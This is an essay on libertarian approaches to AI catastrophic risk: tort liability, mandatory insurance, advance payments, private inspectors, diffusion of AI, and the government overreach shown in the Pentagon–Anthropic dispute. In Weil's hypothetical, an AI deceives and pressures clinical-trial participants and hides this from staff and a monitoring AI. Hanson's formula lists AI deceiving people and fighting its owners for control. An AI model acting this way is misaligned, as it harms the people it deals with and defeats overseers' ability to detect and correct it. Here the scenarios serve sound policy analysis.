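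Expected benefits cannot take the place of consent when developers can ask the public, many of whom would say no. Some people disagree because a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would want the operation, but the surgeon cannot ask that patient. Saner also rejects the appeal to benefits, because people's willingness to accept a risk in exchange for some benefit does not show that anyone may impose it on them, even if they agree that the benefit is larger than the risk.

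The net benefits are also unequal. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that if it doesn't, it has an even chance of adding 20 years to every life. On average, an 80-year-old with eight years left gains eight years and loses 1.6, while a ten-year-old with 72 years left gains eight and loses 14.4. The 80-year-old might reasonably vote for the project and the ten-year-old against it, with neither being wrong about the facts.

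The old man cannot take this gamble without endangering the child, and if her parents stop the project by force, he may lose the extra years. Libertarians can say that the child has a right not to have her life put at risk by the old man, but that he has no right to have a company build something to lengthen his. On this view, neither a majority vote for the project nor a government licence would settle the matter, because people who had never agreed to the risk could still object to it.

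## Could liability, insurance or dispersed power replace central control?

Many libertarians would rather make developers pay for the risks they impose, usually through lawsuits or compulsory insurance, than let officials decide what developers may build. Others would spread AI so widely that no company or government could dominate everyone else. None of these schemes requires a central authority to approve each training run, but most still depend on the state, for example to run the courts or make insurance compulsory.

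### When lawsuits are enough

The standard economic comparison comes from Shavell (1983), whose *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* appeared in a law journal the following year. He named four factors that decide whether a society should rely on liability or on rules made in advance. They point in different directions for small and large AI accidents:

| Liability works better if | An AI assistant deletes a customer's files | A superintelligence escapes |
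|---|---|---|
| The company knows more about the risk than officials do | It does | Nobody knows much |
| The company can pay for all the harm | Easily | No company could |
| Victims will sue | Often | There may be no victims left to sue |
| Lawsuits cost less to run than regulation | Probably, since only actual accidents reach a court | Irrelevant if no court survives |

Shavell thought societies already choose fairly sensibly between liability and regulation. They leave most everyday accidents to the courts and regulate serious dangers to health and the environment.

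He made the comparison more exact in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of causing harm *h*. Society does best if the company minimises the total of precautions and expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But if the company has assets *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*, its own costs are

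*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The company will take only as much care as if the harm were *q* times that smaller amount.

If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $500 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so even if its victims are certain to sue, it expects to lose only 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is 2% of the expected harm. If a $15 billion precaution would remove the danger completely, the company would expect to save money by not buying it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If nobody would be left to sue, liability would give the company no incentive to be careful.

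In Shavell's model, liability alone is the best policy only if victims always sue and companies can pay for the worst harm they could do. If a company's assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, regulation alone is best and adding liability makes no difference. Between these extremes, a state should use both. The regulator cannot tell dangerous companies from safe ones, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability then pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set the standard lower.

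A libertarian who fears cyberattacks on hospitals more than human extinction could therefore reasonably ask for light rules and strong courts. But on Shavell's analysis, someone who thinks a single training run might kill everyone could not rely on the courts unless developers could be made to pay before the disaster.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests that courts make developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened, because courts cannot collect damages after an actual catastrophe.

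He imagines an AI system that manages a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or pressures them, and conceals this from the staff and from the weaker AI that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, and ordinary damages come to $10 million. But an AI that behaves like this might have kept its misconduct hidden until it could do something much worse. If the jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, the expected harm was $2 billion, and each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

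Estimating that 0.2% would be very hard. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury makes it later, after seeing how the system failed. He also expects liability to make developers look for new safety methods, whereas a regulator mostly enforces existing ones.

However, $2 billion covers the risk only if every use of such a system leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten did, the court would have to award $20 billion to have the same effect. The judgment-proof company above imposes an expected harm of $500 billion, and no court could take more than $1 trillion from it. Near misses would therefore have to happen about half the time for the company to face the full cost. If they were much rarer, the company would again be partly judgment-proof. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are rare.

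Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller harms that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe. Readers raised this worry about *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a longer article. He answered that punitive damages should depend on how closely the smaller harm is connected to the catastrophic risk. Under his approach, a court should award a lot if the cheapest way to stop an AI from deceiving patients would also make it less likely to deceive anyone else, but much less if a simple filter on recruitment emails would have been enough.

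American law would have to change first. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages. In Weil's example they are 200 times the ordinary damages. Victims usually also have to show that the developer neglected some reasonable precaution, and deciding not to build the system doesn't count as one. Weil would make developers strictly liable, so they would pay for the harm however careful they were. Courts already apply this rule to some abnormally dangerous activities, but he would prefer legislatures to announce it in advance, because developers change what they do when they expect to pay.

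Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* replaces the jury's estimate with a formula. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI that improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control. Hanson thinks this unlikely to happen soon, but wanted a policy that would help a great deal if he was wrong and cost little if he was right. He argues that there are many near misses for every full disaster of this kind, so punishing the near misses heavily would also deter the disaster. The developer would owe

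*D* = (*M* + *H*) · *F*^*N*.

*H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* is a minimum that makes even a harmless incident expensive. *N* is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the AI improved itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole from other people. *F* is a number above one.

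Suppose *M* is $10 million and an AI does $10 million of damage. If *F* is 3, the developer owes $20 million when none of the conditions contributed, $1.6 billion when four did, and $131 billion when all eight did. With all eight, the developer would owe $5.1 billion if *F* were 2, and $2 quadrillion, which nobody could pay, if *F* were 10. Hanson leaves the values of *M* and *F* for others to argue about, so the formula alone doesn't determine how much a developer would owe.

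Hanson's penalty has also become harsher as AI has changed. Frontier models now routinely act as agents, do a wide range of tasks and help to build their successors, so an ordinary accident could meet three of the conditions. With *F* at 3, the developer would then owe 27 times as much. Lowering *F* would fix this, but it would also weaken the penalty for the incidents that worried Hanson most.

Yudkowsky's reaction was unusually favorable: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." But a worldwide regime is hard to create. A developer could move to a country with weaker courts, and Weil doubts that the United States and China would agree to enforce each other's judgments. He adds that private lawsuits would lose much of their effect if governments took over the leading developers.

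### Making developers buy insurance

Weil and Hanson would both require insurance, so that developers could pay at least part of what they might owe. *Foom Liability*, a reply to Hanson's piece of the same title, describes an initial impression that his proposal was a near-total ban on advanced AI, but concludes that it is preferable to a pause. It suggests cover of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious laboratories.

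Little insurance against an AI catastrophe exists. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), even the most heavily insured companies can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, spread over several policies. AI developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the most likely forms of AI catastrophe. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research.

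Insurance cover of $20 billion would pay for only 0.04% of a $50 trillion harm, so insurance cannot solve the judgment-proof problem by paying for the damage. It may still help, because an insurer with its own money at stake has a reason to inspect the developer. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power stations and charges more for those that do badly. But insurance also makes customers less careful, because someone else will pay. Trout finds that insurance has tended to reduce rare disasters, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, while cover for frequent minor pollution has sometimes made that pollution worse.

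Trout would therefore require only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance. These developers would each need at least $2 billion of cover, only against named catastrophes. They could not use subsidiaries that insure nobody else, because no outside insurer would then inspect them. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of that amount a year. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which a frontier developer could pay.

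However, insurers would probably refuse to sell much more than $500 million in coverage. Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to set up a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear operators did, and threaten to force insurance companies into a joint scheme if the developers don't. A market solution might therefore need the state to compel insurers to sell coverage as well as developers to buy it.

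Insurers have a mixed record on new dangers. Trout thinks they have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures during COVID surprised them. After the attacks, affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the government intervened. Extinction is a worse problem, because an insurer would never have to pay for it and so has no financial reason to charge for the risk. Trout calls such risks uninsurable, and hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes will also make extinction less likely.

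Weil wants the required insurance to grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough capital to cover itself, could not release the model. He admits that this is partly a regulation imposed in advance. In effect, the state would ban uninsured models and let private companies grant exceptions. A developer turned down by one insurer could try another, which is an advantage over a single licensing office. But Trout expects his own scheme to produce a single insurer, and a libertarian might see little difference between that insurer and a regulator. Trout regards having a single insurer as a strength because competing insurers tend to underprice risks and spend too little on preventing them.

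Trout and Weil also disagree about capping developers' liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American nuclear operators to carry insurance, but capped their liability. Trout thinks a high cap would do little damage, because beyond some point a larger possible bill doesn't make anyone more careful. Weil thinks a cap makes sense for nuclear power, if anywhere, because engineers know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody knows how to do this for very capable AI, so he wants developers to bear the largest risks and keep looking for ways to reduce them.

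### Paying everyone in advance

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, proposed in 2023 that developers pay in advance everyone whose life they put at risk. He called this "apocalypse insurance", though it is closer to a fee than to insurance. Nozick had considered a similar payment.

Payment in advance avoids the judgment-proof problem. A company worth $1 trillion could not pay for $50 trillion of harm, but it could pay the expected $500 billion beforehand. It would also have good reason to spend $15 billion on a precaution that reduced the bill to zero. Soares argues that even a strict libertarian should accept requiring payment in advance, because risking other people's lives when you cannot pay for the harm is an indirect kind of theft. He would apply the same rule to aeroplanes, whose owners would owe a tiny amount to the people they fly over.

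One reader estimated that the industry might owe $7.6 trillion, or about $100 billion a year for 77 years. He valued the world at twenty times its yearly output of about $100 trillion, then multiplied that value by the forecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. The table repeats his calculation with two higher risks, including the 3% that AI specialists gave in the same tournament. Many people who work on AI safety put the risk at 10% or more, and some now expect the danger within a decade.

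| Chance of extinction | Period | Payment per year | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 77 years | $100 billion | $12 |
| 3% | 77 years | $780 billion | $97 |
| 10% | 10 years | $20 trillion | $2,500 |

The largest technology companies could afford the first payment, since together they already spend more than $100 billion a year on data centres. The last payment would take a fifth of world output and end the industry. The scheme would therefore be an ordinary tax if the forecasters are right and a ban if the more worried researchers are right. All three figures are probably too low, because the reader put no separate value on human lives. At $10 million a life, eight billion people are worth forty times his figure for the world.

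Soares did not offer this as a finished policy, and readers found several problems with it. Nobody has the data to calculate the price, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A government that chose the estimate could tax any activity out of existence by declaring it dangerous, and it would be charging people for harm they had not done. The reader who produced the $100 billion figure noted that, under his formula, anyone whose work had a one in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. He was unsure whether this was absurd or fair.

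Some people might also refuse to accept the risk at any price. One reader would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but said that if he already had $50 million, he would refuse any sum. If everyone's consent is required, one such person could block the project. If a court instead sets a price that everyone has to accept, the developers are buying something its owners did not agree to sell, which is hard to reconcile with voluntary trade.

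Soares would let developers pay partly with a share of the wealth their AI might create. A company that planned to keep 10% of that wealth could promise to keep only 9%. That promise would be worth far more than $100 billion a year on paper, but the company would have given up nothing yet and the danger would be the same. Without such promises, though, the fee might ban a project with a 0.38% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of making everyone's lives much better.

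Soares would prefer to enforce the payments without violence, by having people and companies refuse to trade with any developer that had not paid. Chip makers could do this effectively because there are so few of them. But each supplier would profit by selling to a developer that the others had shut out, so the boycott would have its own collective-action problem. Soares doubts that the world could organise it. He supports a halt enforced by an alliance of states because states have managed something similar with nuclear weapons. He describes this as a last resort after years of unsuccessful technical research, and does not expect it to work either.

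### Private inspectors with public licences

Governments could also keep the power to require safety but leave the details to private companies. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described such a system, "regulatory markets", in 2023. A government would set targets and license private regulators to meet them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed its targets.

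This answers part of Hayek's complaint about central planners, because no single office has to work out how to make a model safe. It suits driverless cars, since a government can count deaths per million miles and compare one regulator's customers with another's. A government would have no comparable count for superintelligence before the first disaster. Developers would also be tempted to hire the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. To prevent this, the government would need enough experts to judge the private regulators' work, so it would still need much of the knowledge that the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

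California considered a related idea for more than a year. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the first version of the bill would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over models that a private body had certified, much as makers of approved medical devices are protected under *Riegel v. Medtronic*. The state's attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies.

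By July 2026, the bill had changed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version that offered no immunity and under which a state commission would have written both minimum standards and more demanding ones for auditors to apply. Several technology trade associations opposed it.

The governor signed a weaker version on 9 September. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to decide how to recognise "independent verification organizations". These auditors may not accept fees that depend on their findings, and the agency must decide when to suspend them. But no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court must treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. Virginia has also enacted a measure on such organisations, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative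 Tracker* (2026).

The Californian law is mild because its verifiers, like the auditors promised under the White House accord, depend on developers choosing to cooperate. A good audit could help a careful developer in court, so the state still puts pressure on developers mainly through liability. That pressure may improve ordinary products, but it wouldn't stop a developer determined to build superintelligence first.

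Anthropic now wants much stronger enforcement of private inspection than it did before. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that in 2024 the company wanted to develop outside testing gradually. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders for danger from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research. The testers would be private, but the government would block or reverse the release of models that failed, as aviation regulators ground unsafe aircraft.

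### Giving everyone the technology

All the schemes so far try to make a few developers more careful. Other people worry more that those developers, or a government that controls them, will gain too much power. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up inventions that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. His examples include better air filters and vaccines against epidemics, stronger encryption, and software that programmers can prove free of certain faults.

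Buterin hopes that defensive inventions can make much of Bostrom's preventive policing unnecessary. The state would then do little except perhaps pay for some of the research. The approach is promising against hackers and terrorists, who rely on particular weaknesses that others can repair. Nobody knows what would protect people from a superintelligence that could find weaknesses faster than they could repair them.

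Buterin has not ruled out force. In January 2025, he recommended liability as a first step and described a stronger measure in case it failed. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies, which could cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Permission would cover all chips or none, so no government could switch off its rivals and carry on alone. This would guard against favouritism better than the American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's treaty. It would still be a worldwide off switch, and governments would have to force chip makers to install it.

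Publishing a model's weights spreads power more directly. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and change the model, even if the developer or a government objects. This requires no state coercion, but the state loses most of its control over later harm and can only pursue the individuals who misuse the model, as it does with other crimes.

Dispersing AI through open models also weakens liability. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta responsible if terrorists used one of its open models to build a biological weapon. But no court would make Meta pay if Chinese developers learned from the model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system injured people. Weil concludes that open models may need direct regulation, so dispersing AI is harder to combine with relying on the courts than a libertarian might hope.

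Open models usually lag behind the best private ones, and whoever has the best one might still dominate the rest. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, considers how to prevent this. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Michael Dickens does not mean that the public should vote on what a single AI does, which would let a majority impose its wishes on everyone. He means that each person would have an AI of their own:

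1. Give everyone a personal assistant that is capable but not superintelligent.
2. Improve it slightly, so that the new version could not defeat all the old ones combined.
3. Give everyone the new version, and repeat.

A developer that kept a new version for itself would then risk an unwinnable conflict with the rest of the world. Dickens thinks there is perhaps a 1% to 10% chance that this risk would persuade the leading developer to keep sharing, and he would much rather pause development.

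The steps would have to be small. Suppose one developer runs 20% of the world's AI chips and everyone else runs the other 80%. If power depends only on the number of chips and how well the models use them, the developer would equal everyone else combined once its models were four times as effective per chip. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer that secretly stopped sharing its methods would reach that point in about nine months, assuming no one else improved. At the older threefold estimate, it would take about fifteen months. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that other people would have to discover the secret within months.

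Dickens also doubts that equal access would make people safe from one another. If attacking is easier than defending, a few people with personal superintelligences could do catastrophic damage, as in Bostrom's story about easily made nuclear weapons. Many powerful AIs with different goals might also go to war, take revenge, or threaten to cause terrible suffering to get their way, and some might do it. Equal access would also do little for beings that cannot assert their rights, such as chickens on factory farms, because nobody will give them superintelligent assistants.

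His plan would need nearly as much enforcement as a pause. It requires AI to improve slowly and in public, so Dickens thinks governments would have to sign a binding agreement, ban AI from rapidly improving itself, monitor the chips, and be able to shut down the data centres of anyone who broke the rules.

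## Can governments be trusted with control over AI?

Nearly every scheme for limiting AI, including several that libertarians favour, gives some government the power to punish developers or shut them down. An honest and competent government might use this power only against dangerous projects, but libertarians argue that we should judge the power by how actual governments have used similar powers.

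### Whom a regulator serves

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and benefit from it. Suppose a rule earns five established companies an extra $1 billion a year by raising prices for 300 million customers. Each company gains $200 million and will hire lobbyists to keep the rule, while each customer loses about $3.33 and will probably never hear of the rule. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator serves the industry it oversees.

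The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided what routes each American airline could fly, is a standard example. The board rejected all 79 companies that applied to enter the scheduled airline business between 1950 and 1974.

AI developers could capture a regulator by getting it to refuse licences to newcomers or by persuading it to set a low safety standard. Someone who fears superintelligence might tolerate the refusal of licences, because fewer developers means fewer chances of a disaster, but a low safety standard would defeat the purpose of regulation.

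Secrecy makes capture harder to notice. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel that advises the Pentagon on future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a frontier developer, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms maker Anduril (IBTimes UK, *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*, 2026). Three watchdog groups sued under a law that requires many federal advisory committees to hold public meetings and have a balanced membership. In November, a judge called the panel's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records. The nonprofit running the project says participants gain no advantage in winning contracts, but outsiders cannot check this.

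Governments also exempt themselves from their own rules. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. American nuclear testing in the 1950s shows what can go wrong. The Atomic Energy Commission both developed the bombs and judged whether the tests were safe, and it assured people living downwind of the Nevada test site that they were in no danger. A judge later held the government liable for ten people's cancers, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because citizens generally cannot sue the government over its policy choices. Congress created a compensation fund in 1990.

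An exemption like this would be especially bad for a limit on superintelligence. A misaligned model is no safer when an army owns it, and if the limit covered only companies, the most dangerous work could continue in government programs, where the public is least able to see it.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew mainly during three crises: the two world wars and the Great Depression. After each crisis, it gave up some of its new powers but never shrank to its former size. Higgs called this a ratchet effect. Henderson (1987), in *How Big Government Gets That Way*, a review of the book, gives many of his examples:

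| Power | During the crisis | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Top federal income tax rate | Rose from 7% to 77% in the First World War | Never fell below 24% |
| Railways | The government took them over in the First World War | Their owners got them back, but a federal commission controlled rates and the building and closing of lines |
| Farm prices | The government fixed them in the Depression | It was still doing so in 1987 |
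| Tax withholding | Began in the Second World War | Still in use |
| Conscription | Began in 1940, before the United States entered the war | Lasted until 1973, apart from one year |

Higgs explained the ratchet partly by what people learn from a crisis. They find that the new power has not destroyed their other freedoms, though its opponents predicted it would, and some of them begin to profit from it. Courts also approve emergency measures and then follow their own precedents. In 1944, for example, the Supreme Court let a wartime agency cut off a fuel dealer's supplies for breaking rationing rules, although no statute provided for that penalty. But a crisis does not always expand government power. When unemployment reached 18% in 1894, President Grover Cleveland refused to create public works jobs, and most Americans supported him.

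Measures of the government's size also show a ratchet. According to Higgs (2013), in *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century*, more than 5,000 boards, committees and other agencies ran the American economy in the First World War. The economist Jeffrey Rogers Hummel finds that federal spending as a share of the economy settled about 50% above its prewar level after the Civil War, though it later declined slightly. Econlib extends the argument to surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis.

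Sweden is often raised as an objection because it built a large state without fighting in either world war. Its history shows that governments can grow without a war, but not that wars leave them unchanged. In a 2014 exchange on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan found the example impressive, while Higgs protested that the discussion had little to do with what he had claimed.

Governments have also given back a lot of power. The top tax rate rose by 70 percentage points in the First World War and later fell by 53, about three-quarters of the increase. Henderson criticises Higgs for giving little weight to the end of conscription and to the deregulation of transport, banking and oil. Higgs thought President Nixon ended the draft for political advantage rather than out of respect for rights. Henderson agrees but thinks freedom is just as valuable when politicians offer it to win votes.

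Nixon could win votes this way because the draft threatened millions of families. A limit on training compute would directly affect very few voters, but the companies it restrained would spend heavily to repeal it. Hardly anyone would have as strong a reason to lobby against the monitoring that enforced it. The monitoring could therefore outlast the limit, which is close to the worst outcome for both libertarians and people who fear superintelligence.

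### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In June 2024, Anthropic agreed to supply its model Claude to the American military for classified work. The contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that identify, track and kill people without any human involvement, as Mounk and Ball recount in a podcast conversation. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept both limits. That autumn, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, decided the limits were too burdensome and tried to renegotiate them.

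In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why Anthropic refused to give up these two limits. The government may buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them.

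The Pentagon replied that it wanted neither. DW quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. The department asked only for permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", so that a company could not jeopardise its operations. But this phrase covers more than it seems to because, as Ball points out, American national security law does not count analysing data the government has already acquired as surveillance. The Pentagon could therefore have done what Amodei feared without breaking Parnell's word in the legal sense.

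According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, 27 February to give in. Officials threatened to cancel the contract and to declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company. They also threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Amodei observed that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

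Anthropic did not give in. That Friday, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that companies in the military's supply chain could not do any business with Anthropic. In March, the department formally designated the company a risk under two laws. Challenges under one of those laws go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

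In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against them permanently on 27 August. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) sets out her reasons. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. In it, he assumed that Anthropic could still access its models after the military had installed them, a claim the government later dropped. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also noted the government was still discussing sensitive work involving Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, which it would be unlikely to do if it suspected the company of sabotage.

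A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the department had good reason to worry. Restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

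| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Had Anthropic had a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation cancelled, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

The courts differed partly because they applied different laws. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the Washington court held that, under its law, a supplier can "manipulate" a product by training restrictions into it, even openly and with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries. In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*,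 she warned that contractors must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated supply chain risks themselves.

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can make contractors stop using Claude in their work for it, but it can no longer forbid them to deal with Anthropic in their other business.

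The Pentagon has good reason not to rely on software that may refuse an order, and even Lin agreed that it may choose its suppliers. But Hegseth's announcement went far beyond choosing a supplier. In the philosophy of coercion, declining to buy Claude counts as withholding a benefit, whereas cutting Anthropic off from willing customers leaves the company worse off than if it had never dealt with the Pentagon.

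In this case, the state tried to force a developer to remove safeguards, whereas advocates of limits imagine it forcing developers to accept them. If training a model to refuse some requests counts as manipulating it, officials could treat almost any built-in safeguard as a security risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the same reasoning would cover a haulage contractor that refused to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection.

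### Two lessons from the dispute

Several groups that defend free markets or free speech supported Anthropic in court, including the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression. The Cato Institute later cited the dispute as a reason to worry about vague wording in the White House accord. Libertarians conclude that a government will use a broad power against people who annoy it, whatever the power's original purpose.

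This is a good argument against broad powers, but refusing to regulate AI would not necessarily protect developers. The Pentagon did not need an AI law, because it relied on procurement law and threatened to use a statute from 1950. A libertarian who wants to prevent another such dispute should therefore care at least as much about repealing old powers as about blocking new ones.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, took a different lesson from it. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms too if he had been defense secretary. He imagines Musk reserving the right to switch off the military's satellite internet during any war that Congress had not authorised. But he objects to the government's attempt to destroy a company for declining to sell on the government's terms. He also thinks officials have many quieter ways to pressure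 AI companies, which need permits for power plants, fear antitrust cases, and depend on chip makers and investors that have government contracts.

Patel estimates the cost of mass surveillance in the United States, which has about 100 million security cameras. He supposes that a model examines one frame from each camera every ten seconds, using 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) per frame. At 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost about $30 billion a year. If the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold every year, as he assumes, the same surveillance would cost $300 million a year two years later. Bostrom's necklaces would cost several thousand times as much, though they would cover the whole world.

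As mass surveillance gets cheaper, companies can also do less to prevent it by refusing to help. Patel expects that by 2028 the government could conduct this surveillance with open models, whose makers cannot stop the government from using them. Spreading AI widely, which many libertarians recommend as a protection against the state, would then remove one of the few parties able to refuse. He thinks the only remaining barrier would be a public expectation that American governments do not spy on everyone. He admires Anthropic for helping to establish that expectation, but acknowledges that he has no real solution.

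### Dean Ball's one exception

Dean Ball's views do not fully support either side. He worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was the main staff author of its AI Action Plan. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he calls himself a classical liberal who regards the state as a "tragic necessity". He opposes new laws on algorithmic discrimination, addiction and pricing, official rules on misinformation, and taxes meant to protect jobs from AI. He especially dislikes letting judges and juries second-guess how companies design their algorithms, so he also disagrees with the libertarians who would leave AI to the courts.

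Ball nevertheless wants the state to manage the risk of catastrophic misuse. He gives four reasons:

1. Such catastrophes would kill many people and cause enormous destruction.
2. National defence is one of the main reasons for having a state.
3. Companies have too little incentive to prevent them, because the damage could far exceed what any company is worth.
4. National security officials will seek control of AI anyway once models can serve as weapons.

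Ball thinks the fourth reason may be the most important. He fears that officials will keep frontier AI for themselves and people they approve of, which would give the government an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the benefits. He would rather give the state a small, clearly defined role early on, while other libertarians usually treat its tendency to seek power as a reason to give it no power at all. He wants private institutions to stand between the state and the developers, and borrows the economist Tyler Cowen's phrase "sustainable methods of perpetual interference".

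Higgs's history offers some support for this strategy, since governments that write rules in a panic tend to take broad powers. But critics can also draw on it, because small powers can grow. The law that the D.C. Circuit applied to Anthropic was passed by Congress in 2018 as a narrow measure on supply chains. One of Ball's readers worried that even a government review of models before release could be premature and invite the takeover by security agencies that Ball wants to prevent.

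Ball says some opponents of regulation suspect him of secretly working for regulatory capture, or of being a closet Democrat or a closet effective altruist, a member of a movement that has funded much AI safety research. He in turn accuses libertarians of denying catastrophic risks in increasingly elaborate ways as the evidence for those risks grows. His criticism seems fair against anyone who still doubts that models can help with serious cyberattacks, but less fair against someone who accepts the danger and thinks the state would make it worse.

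People who fear superintelligence have the opposite complaint, that Ball's rules would do too little. A reader asked Ball why he was sceptical of extinction when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton had warned about AI safety for years. Much of his answer is in Hyperdimensional's *2023*. He thinks many people in AI safety assume a superintelligence could do almost anything and are vague about how. He also rejects the idea that a single model could change the world too quickly for people to influence the result. If he is wrong, his rules would restrain hackers and terrorists but do little about a misaligned model inside its developer's data centre.

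The dispute with the Pentagon confirmed many of his fears. He says he found it hard to decide to draw "a firm line in the sand" against the government's treatment of the AI industry. He still supports a role for the state, consistent with his fourth reason. He thinks the government has already begun to seek control, and that people who distrust it can now influence only the form that control takes.

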